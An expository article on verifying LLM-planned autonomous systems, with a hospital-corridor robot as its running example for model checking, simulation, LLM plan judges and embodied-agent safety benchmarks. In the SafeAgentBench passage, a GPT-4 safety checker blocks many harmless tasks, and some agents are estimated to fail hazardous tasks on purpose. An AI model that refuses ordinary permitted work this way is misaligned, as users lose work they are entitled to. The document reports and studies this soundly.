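# Combining simulation, model checking and LLM reasoning to verify systems that perceive, decide and act

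## The control loop and three ways of checking it

Verifying an autonomous system means checking whether its behaviour meets stated requirements. Autonomous systems such as delivery robots, self-driving cars and software agents that operate other programs perceive their surroundings, decide what to do and act. Since about 2022, engineers have used large language models (LLMs) for part of the deciding. LLMs are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and can turn an instruction such as "make a salad" into a list of steps. This plan can read well and still be wrong. Engineers have three main ways of checking it: a model checker searches all the behaviours of a mathematical model of the system, a simulator runs some behaviours in an artificial world, and an LLM can read the plan and list its faults.

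### The loop and the LLM's place in it

An autonomous system works in a cycle. It observes its situation through a camera or, if it is a software agent, through the text of a web page. It then decides on an action, carries it out and observes again, because the situation has changed. In *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) call a planner closed-loop if it makes at least one new plan during the run from updated information, and open-loop if it keeps its first plan. They argue that open-loop planning is hard to rely on in the physical world because the LLM's plan may be wrong, the robot may fail at a step of a correct plan, and the surroundings may change on their own.

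Designers of a closed-loop system must still decide how often it should observe the world and replan. Most of the systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed replan either after every action or only when an action fails, and their designers rarely justify the choice. The choice matters because a robot that replans only on failure keeps relying on its initial assumptions until an action fails.

The LLM can do different jobs in this cycle. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, it works as a planner. It scores how well each of the robot's trained skills fits the instruction, and the system multiplies that score by the estimated chance that the skill will succeed in the current state. In ViLaIn, the LLM works as a translator, turning an instruction and an observed scene into PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which describes a task by its objects, starting state and goal. A conventional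 planning program then searches for the steps. An LLM can also act as a judge of a plan that came from elsewhere, or it can choose actions directly, as in RT-2, a vision-language-action model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements coded as tokens, in the same way as words.

Translation seems the safest of these jobs because a reliable program does the reasoning afterwards, but the translation must be both well formed and semantically correct, meaning that it says what its author intended. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which an LLM translates a scheduling problem for a logic solver. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex on Tuesday or Thursday. The first translation stated those facts but left out that each person is busy on the other days. A solver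 could then have booked the meeting for Wednesday without breaking any constraint it had received.

Readable language inside a robot is also weak evidence about what the robot will do. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited 105 papers on agents that use language to act in an environment. Only 30 reported a case of the full loop, in which an observed outcome led to a revision that changed a later decision or attempt.

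### A robot and a corridor

One example is a hospital robot that carries parcels to a ward through a narrow corridor. It may enter the corridor only when nobody is in it. Its plan is to wait at the entrance, look, and go as soon as the corridor is clear.

A mathematical check needs this situation described as a transition system. The textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) defines a transition system as a set of states (some of them starting states), a set of actions, the moves that the actions allow between states, and a label on each state listing the atomic propositions true in it. An atomic proposition is a basic true-or-false statement. We need only two here, *occupied* for "somebody is in the corridor" and *enter* for "the robot is crossing the threshold at this moment". The robot starts in either of the waiting states.

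| State | Propositions true in it | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting, corridor occupied | *occupied* | Waiting, occupied; waiting, clear |
| Waiting, corridor clear | none | Entering, clear; entering, occupied |
| Entering, corridor clear | *enter* | Delivered |
| Entering, corridor occupied | *enter*, *occupied* | Delivered |
| Delivered | none | Delivered |

In the second row, the robot goes because it has just seen an empty corridor, and somebody may or may not step in while it rolls forward. The model allows both outcomes but doesn't specify how likely each is. A trace is one path through the table, together with the actions taken along the way.

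The rule itself goes into a temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) states what must hold along a sequence of states, and in LTL the corridor rule reads

G(enter → not occupied).

G means "always", so whatever is in the brackets must hold in every state of the trace. The arrow means "if … then", and an if-then statement is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. The formula therefore requires *occupied* to be false when the robot is crossing the threshold, and requires nothing of the robot while it waits. The direction of the arrow is easy to get wrong. G(not occupied → enter) is also well formed, but it would require the robot to be crossing the threshold whenever the corridor is clear, including after the parcel has arrived.

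LTL has three more basic operators: F ("at some point"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). F matters here because a robot that never moves satisfies the corridor rule. Rules of the form "nothing bad ever happens" are safety properties, and they need to be paired with a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. For this robot, the liveness property is F *delivered*, where *delivered* is a third proposition that is true in the last state of the table.

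### Model checking

Model checking is an algorithmic search for a violation among all the behaviours of such a model. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis invented it in the early 1980s, working independently in the United States and France. Their *Model Checking* explains that earlier verification required a person to construct a proof by hand, and that their method replaced the proof with a search. The program takes the transition system and the formula, and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, which is a trace that violates the formula. On large models, it may also run out of memory and give no answer.

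For the corridor, the checker has only a tiny search to do. It looks for a violation of the rule, a reachable state where *enter* and *occupied* are both true. It starts from the two waiting states and follows every move, seven in all, until it finds no new states. It reaches "entering, occupied", so it reports a two-state counterexample in which the robot waits with the corridor clear, then enters with the corridor occupied. The robot saw nobody and went, and a person stepped in. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for LTL formulas in general, the checker turns the negated formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the violating traces, then searches for a trace that the model and the automaton share.

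Baier and Katoen illustrate this familiar programming mistake, treating "check, then act" as a single step, with three small processes that share a number *x*, which should stay between 0 and 200. One process subtracts 1 whenever it finds *x* above 0, and another resets *x* to 0 when it reaches 200. If the first process tests *x* at 200 and the second resets it before the subtraction, *x* ends at −1. Model checking found an error of this kind in the control software of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, and an identical bug that testing had missed froze the software during a flight experiment 96 million kilometres from Earth.

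A counterexample can result from an inaccurate model, a formula that misstates the requirement, or a bad design, and it does not show which. Here the design is bad. Suppose the hospital fits a barrier that lets people leave the corridor but not enter it, and the robot closes this barrier before it looks. The table then no longer contains the move from "waiting, clear" to "entering, occupied", so the forbidden state is unreachable and the checker confirms the rule. The property F delivered still fails. Its counterexample is a loop in which somebody stays in the corridor for ever, so the robot never stops waiting. If the engineer adds the assumption that the corridor always clears eventually, this property holds too.

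A pass therefore covers all of the model's behaviours, including the unlucky ones, rather than a sample of them. It applies to the hospital only if the model's assumptions, such as a working barrier, hold there.

Yes-or-no states describe the robot's decisions better than its motion. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) applied model checking to the program that makes the decisions and left the continuous side to probabilistic, analytical and deductive methods. Two further temporal logics can handle some of the continuous side.

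Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is used to specify how probable a behaviour must be. It needs a probabilistic model, the simplest being a Markov chain, where the next state depends only on the current one and every move has a known probability. If the system also has a choice of actions, the model is a Markov decision process, and the rule for choosing an action is called a policy. The lecture slides for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, contain a chain in which an attempt succeeds with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves the system trying again. The probability of success before any failure is 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.01² × 0.98 and so on, which comes to 98/99, or about 0.990. That chain would satisfy a requirement written with the operator P>0.98, which means that the probability must be greater than 0.98 (PRISM, *The P operator*).

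Signal temporal logic (STL) covers quantities that vary continuously, such as distance and speed. It gives both whether a requirement is met and the margin by which it is met or missed. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a requirement that a gripper close within 0.25 metres of a table. Closing at 0.1 metres satisfies it by a wide margin, closing at 0.2 metres satisfies it by a narrow one, and closing at 0.3 metres violates it, which gives a negative margin.

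### Simulation

A simulator takes the robot's actual control program or plan, an artificial world and a set of starting conditions, and returns one trace per run. The simulation can include details that a five-state transition system of the hospital leaves out, such as a slippery corridor floor, a camera's blind spot, and the robot's width and braking distance. This is the main reason to simulate, because many failures of physical systems arise from such details.

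Simulation can miss faults because it covers only some of the possible runs. If somebody steps in during one crossing in a hundred in the example of the robot without the barrier, a hundred independent simulated deliveries will all look fine with probability 0.99 to the power of 100, about 37%. It takes roughly 300 runs to bring the chance of missing the fault down to 5%, assuming that simulated people step in as often as real ones do. If the simulator's author never made them step in late, no number of runs will expose the problem. A pass shows that the runs tried were good and, if they were sampled randomly, supports a statistical estimate for further runs of the same simulator.

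Engineers use simulation and model checking together even in ordinary hardware and software work. Baier and Katoen recommend running a few simulations first to remove crude errors from the model, then running the computationally intensive model-checking search, and finally using a simulator to replay any counterexample it finds.

A simulator can also run inside the control loop. In *Reason–Imagine–Act* (2026), an LLM proposes driving manoeuvres, and the system simulates the next second of each one in a predictive model of the traffic before the car acts. With this check, the reported collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.20%. A one-second simulation is enough to catch a car about to pull out, but it reveals little about whether the route is sensible.

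### Asking an LLM

An LLM judge takes a goal and a plan as text and returns criticisms, without needing a formal model or a simulated world. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) had the judge list each fault's position in the plan, a verdict (remove this step, or a step is missing here) and a reason. They tried four LLMs on 100 episodes of household tasks, recorded while people operated a simulated robot, and compared the criticisms with human annotations.

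In a single pass, the judges found 68% to 80% of the faulty or missing steps, compared with 22% for a simple rule-based program, and 85% to 100% of their objections were justified. They caught a robot switching off a microwave that it had never switched on, but they also objected to sound plans, such as one in which a robot setting a table had good reason to pick up the same plate twice. When a second LLM revised the plan after each round of criticism, the best pairing found 90% of the faults. Within three rounds, the judge had no further objections to 96.5% of the plans, though a plan could still be wrong when the judge had no objections. The models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the percentages are a better guide to the kind of result to expect than to present performance. Dantas and colleagues put this study among those at high risk of bias and class LLM judgement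 in general as a heuristic with no guarantee of soundness.

Given the corridor plan, an LLM judge might point out that somebody could step in after the robot looks, or it might approve the plan. It could also notice that the robot never picked up the parcel. This is an advantage over the model checker, which tests only the formulas that somebody thought to write. But the judge can make mistakes, so a pass doesn't prove that the plan is correct. Wan and colleagues see a similar trade-off across about 150 methods of checking robot behaviour: the fewer resources a check takes, and the earlier and more often it gives a verdict, the less a good score shows about the task.

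### Closed-loop consistency

The corridor rule is stated in terms of people and a threshold, but the robot has only camera images and motor commands. Whether it keeps the rule depends on what we will call *closed-loop consistency*, which is agreement, throughout a run, between the world, what a system perceives, what its plan assumes and what its actions do. This is a working definition, not an established term with a standard test.

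The agreement can break at any point in the loop. The camera may report an empty corridor when a person is standing behind an open door. It may detect the person while the robot is still following a plan made five minutes earlier. Or the plan may be to wait, but the robot rolls over the threshold because its brakes are worn. The agreement must also hold throughout a run, and the robot without a barrier stops being consistent a second after it looks.

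In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, an agenda from a workshop programme on testing and formal verification, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) trace many failures to the interactions between perception, reasoning, planning and control. They add that developers often build testing, verification and monitoring separately, on assumptions that do not match. In the corridor, for example, the model checker's table lets a person step in at the last moment, a simulator's pedestrians may never do so, and an LLM judge may receive a plan that does not mention pedestrians. The simulator and the judge could then both pass a robot that the model checker rejects, though neither made an error given its own assumptions.

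## Why a plan that passes its check can fail in the world

The model checker rejected the robot without a barrier, but even a checker with no bugs can pass a robot that later drives at somebody. This is possible because of exactly what the checker proves.

### What the check proves

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, write the result of a successful check as

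M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ.

M is the model of the world, written as a transition system. C is the controller, which is the plan written as a small automaton. At each step, the controller reads which propositions are true, outputs an action or nothing, and moves to its next step. Φ is the specification. The product ⊗ combines M and C into one transition system, and ⊨ means "satisfies".

The earlier corridor table combined the robot with its surroundings, but to build the product we need to model them separately. With the barrier closed, M has two states, occupied and clear. An occupied corridor can stay occupied or become clear, and a clear one stays clear. C has three steps. In *look*, the robot moves to *go* if the corridor is clear and otherwise looks again. In *go*, it outputs the action *enter*, and in *done* it does nothing more.

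The construction pairs each state of M with each step of C, which gives six pairs. It adds a move from one pair to another if M allows the change in the corridor and C can take the corresponding step after reading the corridor's current label. Each move carries the propositions true at its start and the action that C outputs. A run can start in any state of M, with C at its first step. Only four of the six pairs are reachable from these starting pairs.

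| Corridor | Robot's step | Action | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied | *look* | none | occupied, *look*; clear, *look* |
| Clear | *look* | none | clear, *go* |
| Clear | *go* | *enter* | clear, *done* |
| Clear | *done* | none | clear, *done* |

The only move with *enter* starts in a clear corridor, so every path satisfies G(enter → not occupied). If the hospital removes the barrier, M gains a move from clear to occupied, and the earlier counterexample reappears in the product as the move from "clear, *look*" to "occupied, *go*".

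Yang and colleagues also prove when the checker's verdict holds for the real system. If M contains every change that the real system allows, then M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ implies that the system's runs satisfy Φ. A real run that violated Φ would also be a path through the product, so the checker would have found it. If M lacks one of those changes, the guarantee no longer holds. An engineer can avoid omissions by letting M change from any state to any other, but checking then takes much more computation and may reject good plans, such as the one that relies on the barrier.

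The theorem represents a real run as a sequence of propositions and actions, and assumes that the propositions were true and the actions happened.

### Four assumptions

To conclude from M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ that the robot will behave safely, an engineer has to assume that

- Φ expresses what its author meant;
- the propositions that the controller reads are true;
- each action has the effect, and takes the time, that the model gives it;
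- the robot executes the plan that the checker passed, on a state that is still current.

The corridor robot can break any of these and the verdict will still be "satisfied", because the checker's only inputs are M, C and Φ, which don't include what happens in the hospital.

Suppose an LLM gets one letter wrong when translating the rule and writes F(enter → not occupied), which requires the if-then statement to hold at some point instead of always. At the first step the robot is only looking, so *enter* is false, the if-then statement is true, and the whole formula is already satisfied. Any robot that starts by looking passes, including the one without a barrier. The formula is well formed and the checker evaluates it correctly, but the formula doesn't express the hospital's rule.

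Now suppose the formula is right, but a nurse is kneeling behind a linen trolley and the robot wrongly classifies the corridor as clear from its camera image. The robot goes from "occupied, *look*" to "occupied, *go*" and drives in while the nurse is there. The product doesn't contain that move, because its controller reads the corridor's state directly from the label and so can't get it wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that their driving controllers carry over to real roads because an object detector was about as accurate on real images as on simulated ones. That is evidence that the propositions are about equally reliable in both settings, but it doesn't show that they are true in either.

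The plan can also fail when the camera is right but the barrier is slow. Suppose the bar takes four seconds to come down, but the model treats it as closed as soon as the robot sends the command. The robot looks after one second and correctly sees a clear corridor. A porter then ducks under the bar, and the robot enters. The corridor has changed from clear to occupied, which M rules out. The result is the same if the motor jams and the bar never moves. The check by Yang and colleagues also assumes that every action succeeds.

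Finally, suppose the bar is down and the corridor is clear, but the robot's computer restarts between *look* and *go*. By the time the robot resumes at *go* ten minutes later, a cleaner has raised the bar and is mopping the floor. The robot enters anyway, relying on its old observation. Or the LLM writes a new plan after the restart and leaves out the look because its notes describe the corridor as clear. The verdict "satisfied" is still correct for the old plan, but nobody has run the checker on the new one.

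A model checker can catch some stale observations if M lets the world change between the steps of the plan. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 2, a language model from 2023, how to turn right at a traffic light. Its plan was to look left for cars, check for pedestrians on the right, then turn. The checker found a path in which a car arrives from the left while the vehicle is checking for pedestrians, and the vehicle turns without looking left again. Yang and colleagues doubt that a person inspecting the plan would have noticed this. After they trained the LLM further, its new plan checked for both in a single step and passed every rule. But their product puts an observation and the action that follows it into the same move, so no time passes between them, whereas a real car needs a moment to start turning. The check can therefore catch information that goes stale between steps, but not within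 a step or during a pause that M leaves out.

An LLM judge that reads only the plan might object to one that a faulty formula wrongly allows, but it cannot help with the nurse, the porter or the cleaner. The plan's text is the same whether or not a nurse is behind the trolley, so the judge cannot tell the two situations apart. It may recommend a sensible precaution, such as confirming that the bar is down, but this adds another proposition that depends on a correct sensor reading. If the robot switches plans afterwards, neither the judge's approval nor the checker's covers the new plan.

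Such a judge can also miss faults visible in the text. In *SafeAgentBench*, Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 read each step of a household robot's plan before execution and stop the robot if the step looked unsafe. This check blocked some hazardous tasks but also many harmless ones. It brought almost no improvement on long tasks with a hidden risk, such as a stove burner that the robot must turn off within two steps.

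### Verifying a neural network alone or with its surroundings

In many robots, the controller is a neural network instead of a small automaton. Engineers can verify it open-loop or closed-loop, but these terms have different meanings here than for planners. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* uses "open-loop" to mean analysing the network in isolation. Such an analysis might prove that the network outputs "brake" for every distance reading below two metres. It works for large networks, but it doesn't prove that the robot stops in time, which also depends on the robot's speed, its brakes, the floor and the accuracy of the reading.

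Closed-loop verification analyses the network together with a model of its environment, so it can prove properties related to collisions. The analysis must track every state the system might be in and, to avoid missing any, includes some that the system can't reach. According to Mitsch, this limits the guarantees in practice to a few seconds at most, which is too short to establish much about a flight of several hours.

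Mitsch proposes to split the verification into two parts. A control envelope lists situations and the outputs allowed in each. A theorem prover shows that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for an unlimited time, and open-loop verification shows that the network stays within it. The proof relies on a model of the environment, so Mitsch adds a monitor that compares the model with the real environment during operation.

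The check of M ⊗ C is closed-loop, while a judge that reads only the plan works open-loop. But the corridor, perception and actions in that loop are all modelled, so it does not include the nurse, the porter or the cleaner.

### Executing plans and scoring safety with completion

Researchers can look for such failures by running LLM plans in simulation. They need to score completion together with safety, just as the corridor rule had to be paired with a liveness property. Dantas and colleagues call the combined measure the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that a system completes correctly without violating the safety property.

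*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these tests, covers 13 systems and 1,312 tasks on websites and Android phones, in simulated homes and with a simulated robot arm. The researchers used GPT-5 to add a risk to existing tasks without giving the user any bad intention. They scored the runs with fixed rules and a GPT-5 judge, and counted only harm that showed up in the environment. The best system completed 35% of its tasks safely.

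| System and setting | Completed, safe | Completed, unsafe | Not completed, safe | Not completed, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, websites | 9.6% | 14.9% | 15.4% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4 Preview, phone | 19.2% | 7.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5, household planning | 24.8% | 41.0% | 5.6% | 28.6% |
| RoboBrain 2.0, household planning | 19.9% | 35.4% | 16.2% | 28.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, robot arm | 35.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% | 25.4% |

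GPT-4 Preview looks safe in the phone tasks mainly because it completed few of them. The 41% for GPT-5 in household planning is more informative. The robot's skills worked well enough to complete those tasks, and the planner received images, a list of the objects and a description of their positions. Bad planning is therefore a more likely cause than misperception or a failed action. A plan check with the right rule could have caught many of these cases in advance.

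A safety rule would have to cover the whole run. One version of the model Qwen3-VL met 74% of the safety conditions on the final state, but only 9% of those that applied along the way. For household planning, Li and colleagues built on IS-Bench, which has 161 scenarios with 388 risks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes IS-Bench as testing whether a robot takes precautions in the right order.

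Planning failures also dominate when no simulator is involved. *SafeMind* (2025) contains 5,558 pairs of an instruction and an image, and GPT-4 judges the proposed actions, which are never executed. Some pairs combine a harmless instruction with a dangerous scene, such as "turn on the microwave" when a cat is inside. GPT-4o avoided the danger in 19% of these scenes and completed 98% of the harmless versions. When the instruction stated the safety requirement, GPT-4o's plans met it 90% of the time. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that LLMs follow a written safety rule much better than they infer an unwritten one. The scores don't show whether GPT-4o overlooked the danger or noticed it and carried on.

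The gap between a plan and its execution is easiest to see when researchers score each stage separately, as *AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) did in 45 simulated rooms. GPT-4 judged whether each plan was complete and coherent, and the simulator then ran it. The table shows the results for ordinary, harmless instructions.

| Model | Valid plan | Successful execution |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 95% | 67% |
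| GLM-4V-9B | 92% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 70% |

Many plans passed the judge and then failed in the simulator. Some failed because the simulator doesn't support every action or object state that a sensible plan may need, so the difference between the two results probably overstates the gap between passing the check and working in the world. Every model identified all the objects, but this perception score counts only the objects' names, so it doesn't rule out perception as a cause of failure. A robot can recognise a stove without noticing that it is on. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) concludes from the same benchmark that many agents perceive hazards but fail to plan around them. The perception score supports only the weaker claim that they can name the objects involved.

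Li and colleagues found another failure between decision and action when they reviewed the phone runs by hand. Late in a run, GPT-5 often stopped following the required output format, which led to repeated, pointless tapping that the scoring could count as unsafe. The cause of an unsafe outcome is harder to find for the robot arm, because OpenVLA-OFT turns images and an instruction directly into movements. It may have missed the hazard, ignored it or moved badly.

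In *SafeAgentBench*, Yin and colleagues tested nine agent designs on 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous. For the hazardous tasks with detailed instructions, they scored the simulator's final state and also had GPT-4 judge the written plan. Sometimes the simulator gave the higher success rate, and sometimes the judge did. With GPT-4 as the planner, Lota-Bench achieved the harmful goal in 60% of tasks according to the simulator and 38% according to the judge. For MLDT, the figures were 54% and 69%. Neither score is a reliable reference. The simulator cannot represent a wet floor, and its physics sometimes causes accidental collisions. People agreed with the judge about 90% of the time, but they were also reading the plans rather than watching them run. The 50 long tasks were scored only by the judge, so the best result, 70% completed and safe, is based on written plans alone.

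Yin and colleagues also estimated how often an agent failed at a hazardous task on purpose. Let θ be the share of harmless tasks that the agent completes, and α the share of hazardous tasks in which it recognises the danger, leaving out the tasks it refuses. The agent should then complete θ(1 − α) of the hazardous tasks. If it completes 70% of the harmless tasks and 56% of the hazardous ones, α is 20%, and it deliberately fails at θα, or 14%, of the hazardous ones. By this estimate, refusals and deliberate failures together stayed below 23% for every design, and bad planning accounted for more of the failures. However, the method counts every failure on a harmless task as bad planning, even when the plan was good and the simulator failed to execute it.

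Newer AI models have replaced most of those in these tests, but they won't remove the limits of testing in simulation. Tests of embodied agents are still concentrated in household simulators, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, and simulated cameras and motors only approximate real ones.

### Why it still pays to check the plan

Many bad plans fail in the model, and it is better to find them there than by letting a robot try them. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) puts a logic program between an LLM planner and the robot to test each planned action against safety rules before anything moves. If an action breaks a rule, the LLM gets the reasons, such as a risk of sparks because the microwave is on and the pot is metal, and repairs the plan. On a set of home safety tasks, the system took no hazardous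 actions and reached 77.3% on a measure of goal completion, the highest of the systems compared. It needed an average of 1.1 rounds of correction. An LLM drafted the rules from safety documents and an expert reviewed each one, producing 92 rules in two days.

The program can also return "unknown". If the scene description leaves out what the pot is made of, the system asks the user instead of assuming the pot is safe. This helps when the description is incomplete but not when it is wrong. Vision models write the description, and if they describe a metal pot as ceramic, the plan passes the check.

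There is some evidence that fixing plans in the model improves execution. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 to prefer driving plans that satisfied more of 15 traffic rules in the model checker. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to over 90%. In a driving simulator, the resulting controllers also satisfied each of the five reported rules more often than before the training.

A passed check is also useful after an accident. If the checker passed the corridor plan and the robot still drove at somebody, the engineer knows that at least one of the four assumptions was false. The engineer can then examine the wording of the rule, the camera images, the timing of the barrier, and the plan the robot was actually running.

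## Turning an LLM's plan into a model and checking it

In the corridor examples, a person wrote the model and the rule. That takes training in logic, and an LLM can write plans far faster than a trained person can formalise them. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, therefore used an LLM for the formalising as well. The LLM reads a plan in English, along with a description of the situation, the possible actions and the goal, and writes a transition system and an LTL formula. NuSMV, an established model checker, then checks whether the system satisfies the formula.

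### From sentences to a transition system

Suppose the hospital robot's plan is to pick up the parcel, close the barrier, and carry the parcel through the corridor. According to the description, the robot can pick up a parcel only if it isn't already holding one, and can close the barrier only if it is open. It can go through the corridor only if it is holding the parcel and the barrier is closed.

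The LLM first turns the facts into variables that are either true or false, here *holding*, *closed* and *delivered*. It then fixes the initial situation, in which all three are false. Each action becomes a guarded transition, which changes the variables only if the action's preconditions hold. A counter, *stage*, puts the actions in order. It starts at 0 and goes up by one with each action, and each action belongs to one stage. Without the counter, the checker would try the actions in every order, and its verdict would no longer be about this plan. In NuSMV, the rule for *delivered* could look like this:

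```
next(delivered) := case
    stage = 2 & holding & closed : TRUE;
    TRUE : delivered;
esac;
```

The second line makes *delivered* true if the robot goes through the corridor at stage 2 with both preconditions met. Otherwise, the third line keeps the old value. The goal becomes F(goal), here F *delivered*. The model then has a single path.

| Stage | *holding* | *closed* | *delivered* | Next action |
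|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | pick up the parcel |
| 1 | true | false | false | close the barrier |
| 2 | true | true | false | carry the parcel through |
| 3 | false | true | true | none |

The parcel arrives at stage 3, so the plan passes. If the last two actions are swapped, the robot tries to go through the corridor at stage 1, when the barrier is still open. The guard is false, so only the stage changes. The robot then closes the barrier, and the plan ends with the robot still holding the parcel, so F *delivered* is false. The trace shows which action had no effect.

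The model includes no people because the description didn't mention any. The verdict therefore applies to a hospital where only the robot changes anything.

F(goal) only requires the goal to hold at some point, so the plan would still pass if a fourth action carried the parcel back. A plan that picks up the parcel twice would also pass, because the second attempt has no effect in the model, whereas planning programs normally reject any plan that contains an impossible step. An engineer can fix the first problem by requiring the goal to hold at the last stage, and the second by adding a variable that becomes true when a precondition fails and requiring it to stay false.

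### Searching for a trace of length k

One of the methods in NuSMV is bounded model checking, which looks for a violating trace with a fixed number of moves, *k*. It doesn't visit the states one by one. It writes a single logical formula that has a solution exactly when such a trace exists:

Init(x₀) ∧ Trans(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬φ(x₀, …, xₖ)

Here x₀ to xₖ are the states of the trace, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The formula is true when the trace begins in an allowed initial state, each state follows from the one before, and the trace violates the requirement φ. A program called a SAT solver then searches for true-or-false values that make the formula true. If it finds them, they give the counterexample state by state.

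As in the earlier barrier example, a counterexample to F *delivered* must end in a loop, since otherwise the parcel could still arrive later. With *k* = 1 or *k* = 2, neither version of the robot's plan has a loop, because the stage changes at every move. With *k* = 3, the trace reaches the last stage, and the state repeats from then on. For the plan in the wrong order, the solver finds a solution in which *delivered* is false in all four states. For the correct plan, the formula has no solution, because *delivered* must be true in the fourth state, which contradicts the last part of the formula.

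Finding no counterexample of length *k* doesn't generally rule out a longer one. For a plan like this, though, the search can stop at *k* = *n* if nothing changes after the last of its *n* actions. The number of facts is a bigger difficulty, because each new variable doubles the number of possible combinations, which seriously limits checking in larger systems.

### How often the verdict is right

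Ramani and colleagues tested the method on plans from PlanBench, a benchmark of planning tasks for LLMs. They simplified its verification task to judging whether a plan is valid, without explaining why. They gave each LLM one worked example of a translation. For comparison, the same LLMs also judged the plans without a model or a checker.

| LLM and method | Unusable outputs | Accuracy on the rest | Share of approved plans that were valid | Share of valid plans approved |
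|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, formal | 6.87% | 95.89% | 99.44% | 93.34% |
| GPT-5, direct | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% | 99.65% |
| GPT-4o, formal | 34.61% | 52.06% | 59.19% | 45.54% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0% | 80.37% | 97.00% | 67.99% |

The formal route was less accurate with both LLMs, and with GPT-5 it took about three times as long. The accuracy figures also overstate how well it performed, because they leave out the outputs that NuSMV could not process. Even with those outputs excluded, GPT-4o's verdicts were close to chance. If they count as errors, accuracy falls to about 89% for GPT-5 and 34% for GPT-4o.

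With GPT-5, most of the errors from formal checking were rejections of valid plans, which is the safer kind of error. But when GPT-5 judged plans directly, a slightly smaller share of the plans it approved were bad. Ramani and colleagues conclude that the experiments confirm the effectiveness of their approach, but on accuracy alone the experiments don't. For someone who only needs a yes or no about plans this simple, asking the LLM directly is the better choice.

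The scores are also a limited measure of the translations, because they only compare the checker's verdict with the correct one, and a wrong model can give the right verdict. Ramani and colleagues noticed that some of GPT-5's models passed without fully matching the plan's intent. GPT-5 can usually tell directly whether a plan works, so it may sometimes write a model to fit its own answer. Testing this would require comparing GPT-5's models with correct ones, which Ramani and colleagues leave to later work.

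The advantage of the formal route is that it produces a model that an engineer can examine. The engineer can read in it that the robot needs a closed barrier, notice that a precondition is missing, and add it. An LLM that judges the plan directly can also explain its verdict, but the explanation may not match how it reached that verdict. If the plan fails the formal check, the counterexample shows where, and other systems use counterexamples to repair plans. NuSMV also returns the same verdict every time it checks the same model and formula, and the engineer can check further rules on that model without asking the LLM again. However, the LLM may write a different model if it translates the same plan again.

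These advantages matter when someone has to approve a plan or investigate an accident, but they are of little use if the model or the formula is wrong.

### Well formed but wrong

The outputs that NuSMV could not process are the less dangerous failures, because they are easy to notice. A well-formed formula with the wrong meaning can produce a false pass, as happened when F replaced G in the corridor rule. The mistake can also be in how the formula's parts are grouped.

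Suppose the hospital wants the parcel delivered and the barrier open again afterwards, so that staff can use the corridor. The three-action plan leaves the barrier closed, so it should fail. The correct formula is

F(delivered ∧ ¬closed),

which requires a moment when the parcel has arrived and the barrier is open. Now suppose the LLM writes

F delivered ∧ F ¬closed.

The two formulas are easy to confuse in English, but the second allows the barrier to be open and the parcel to arrive at different times. The barrier is open at stage 0, before the robot has done anything, and the parcel arrives at stage 3, so both halves of the formula are true and the plan passes. Dantas and colleagues call this problem false assurance.

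The best-known figures on such errors come from *Planetarium*, in which Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked LLMs to translate descriptions of planning tasks into the planning language PDDL. The tasks involved stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

One task can have many correct PDDL versions, so comparing the text would reject good translations. Zuo and colleagues turn each version into a graph that links the objects to the facts about them. They add any facts that the goal doesn't state but that must be true whenever it is reached. Two versions are equivalent if some one-to-one matching of their objects makes the graphs identical.

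A parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations, and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% were correct. In roughly seven cases out of ten, a planner would have found a working plan for the wrong task. Gemma 2 27B, the best model with extra training on such translations, got 34.2% correct. Many errors came from adding object types that the supplied domain did not have, rather than from misunderstanding the text, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these additions.

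Those figures are now out of date, although Dantas and colleagues still relied on them in 2026 when they called specification the bottleneck. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on up to 60 Planetarium problems. GPT-5.5 translated 93.2% correctly at the first attempt and Claude Opus 4.7 translated 96.7%. After up to two rounds of repair, Opus 4.7 reached 100%. The small model GPT-4.1-mini got only 18.3% right at the first attempt, which suggests that the sample wasn't much easier than the original test.

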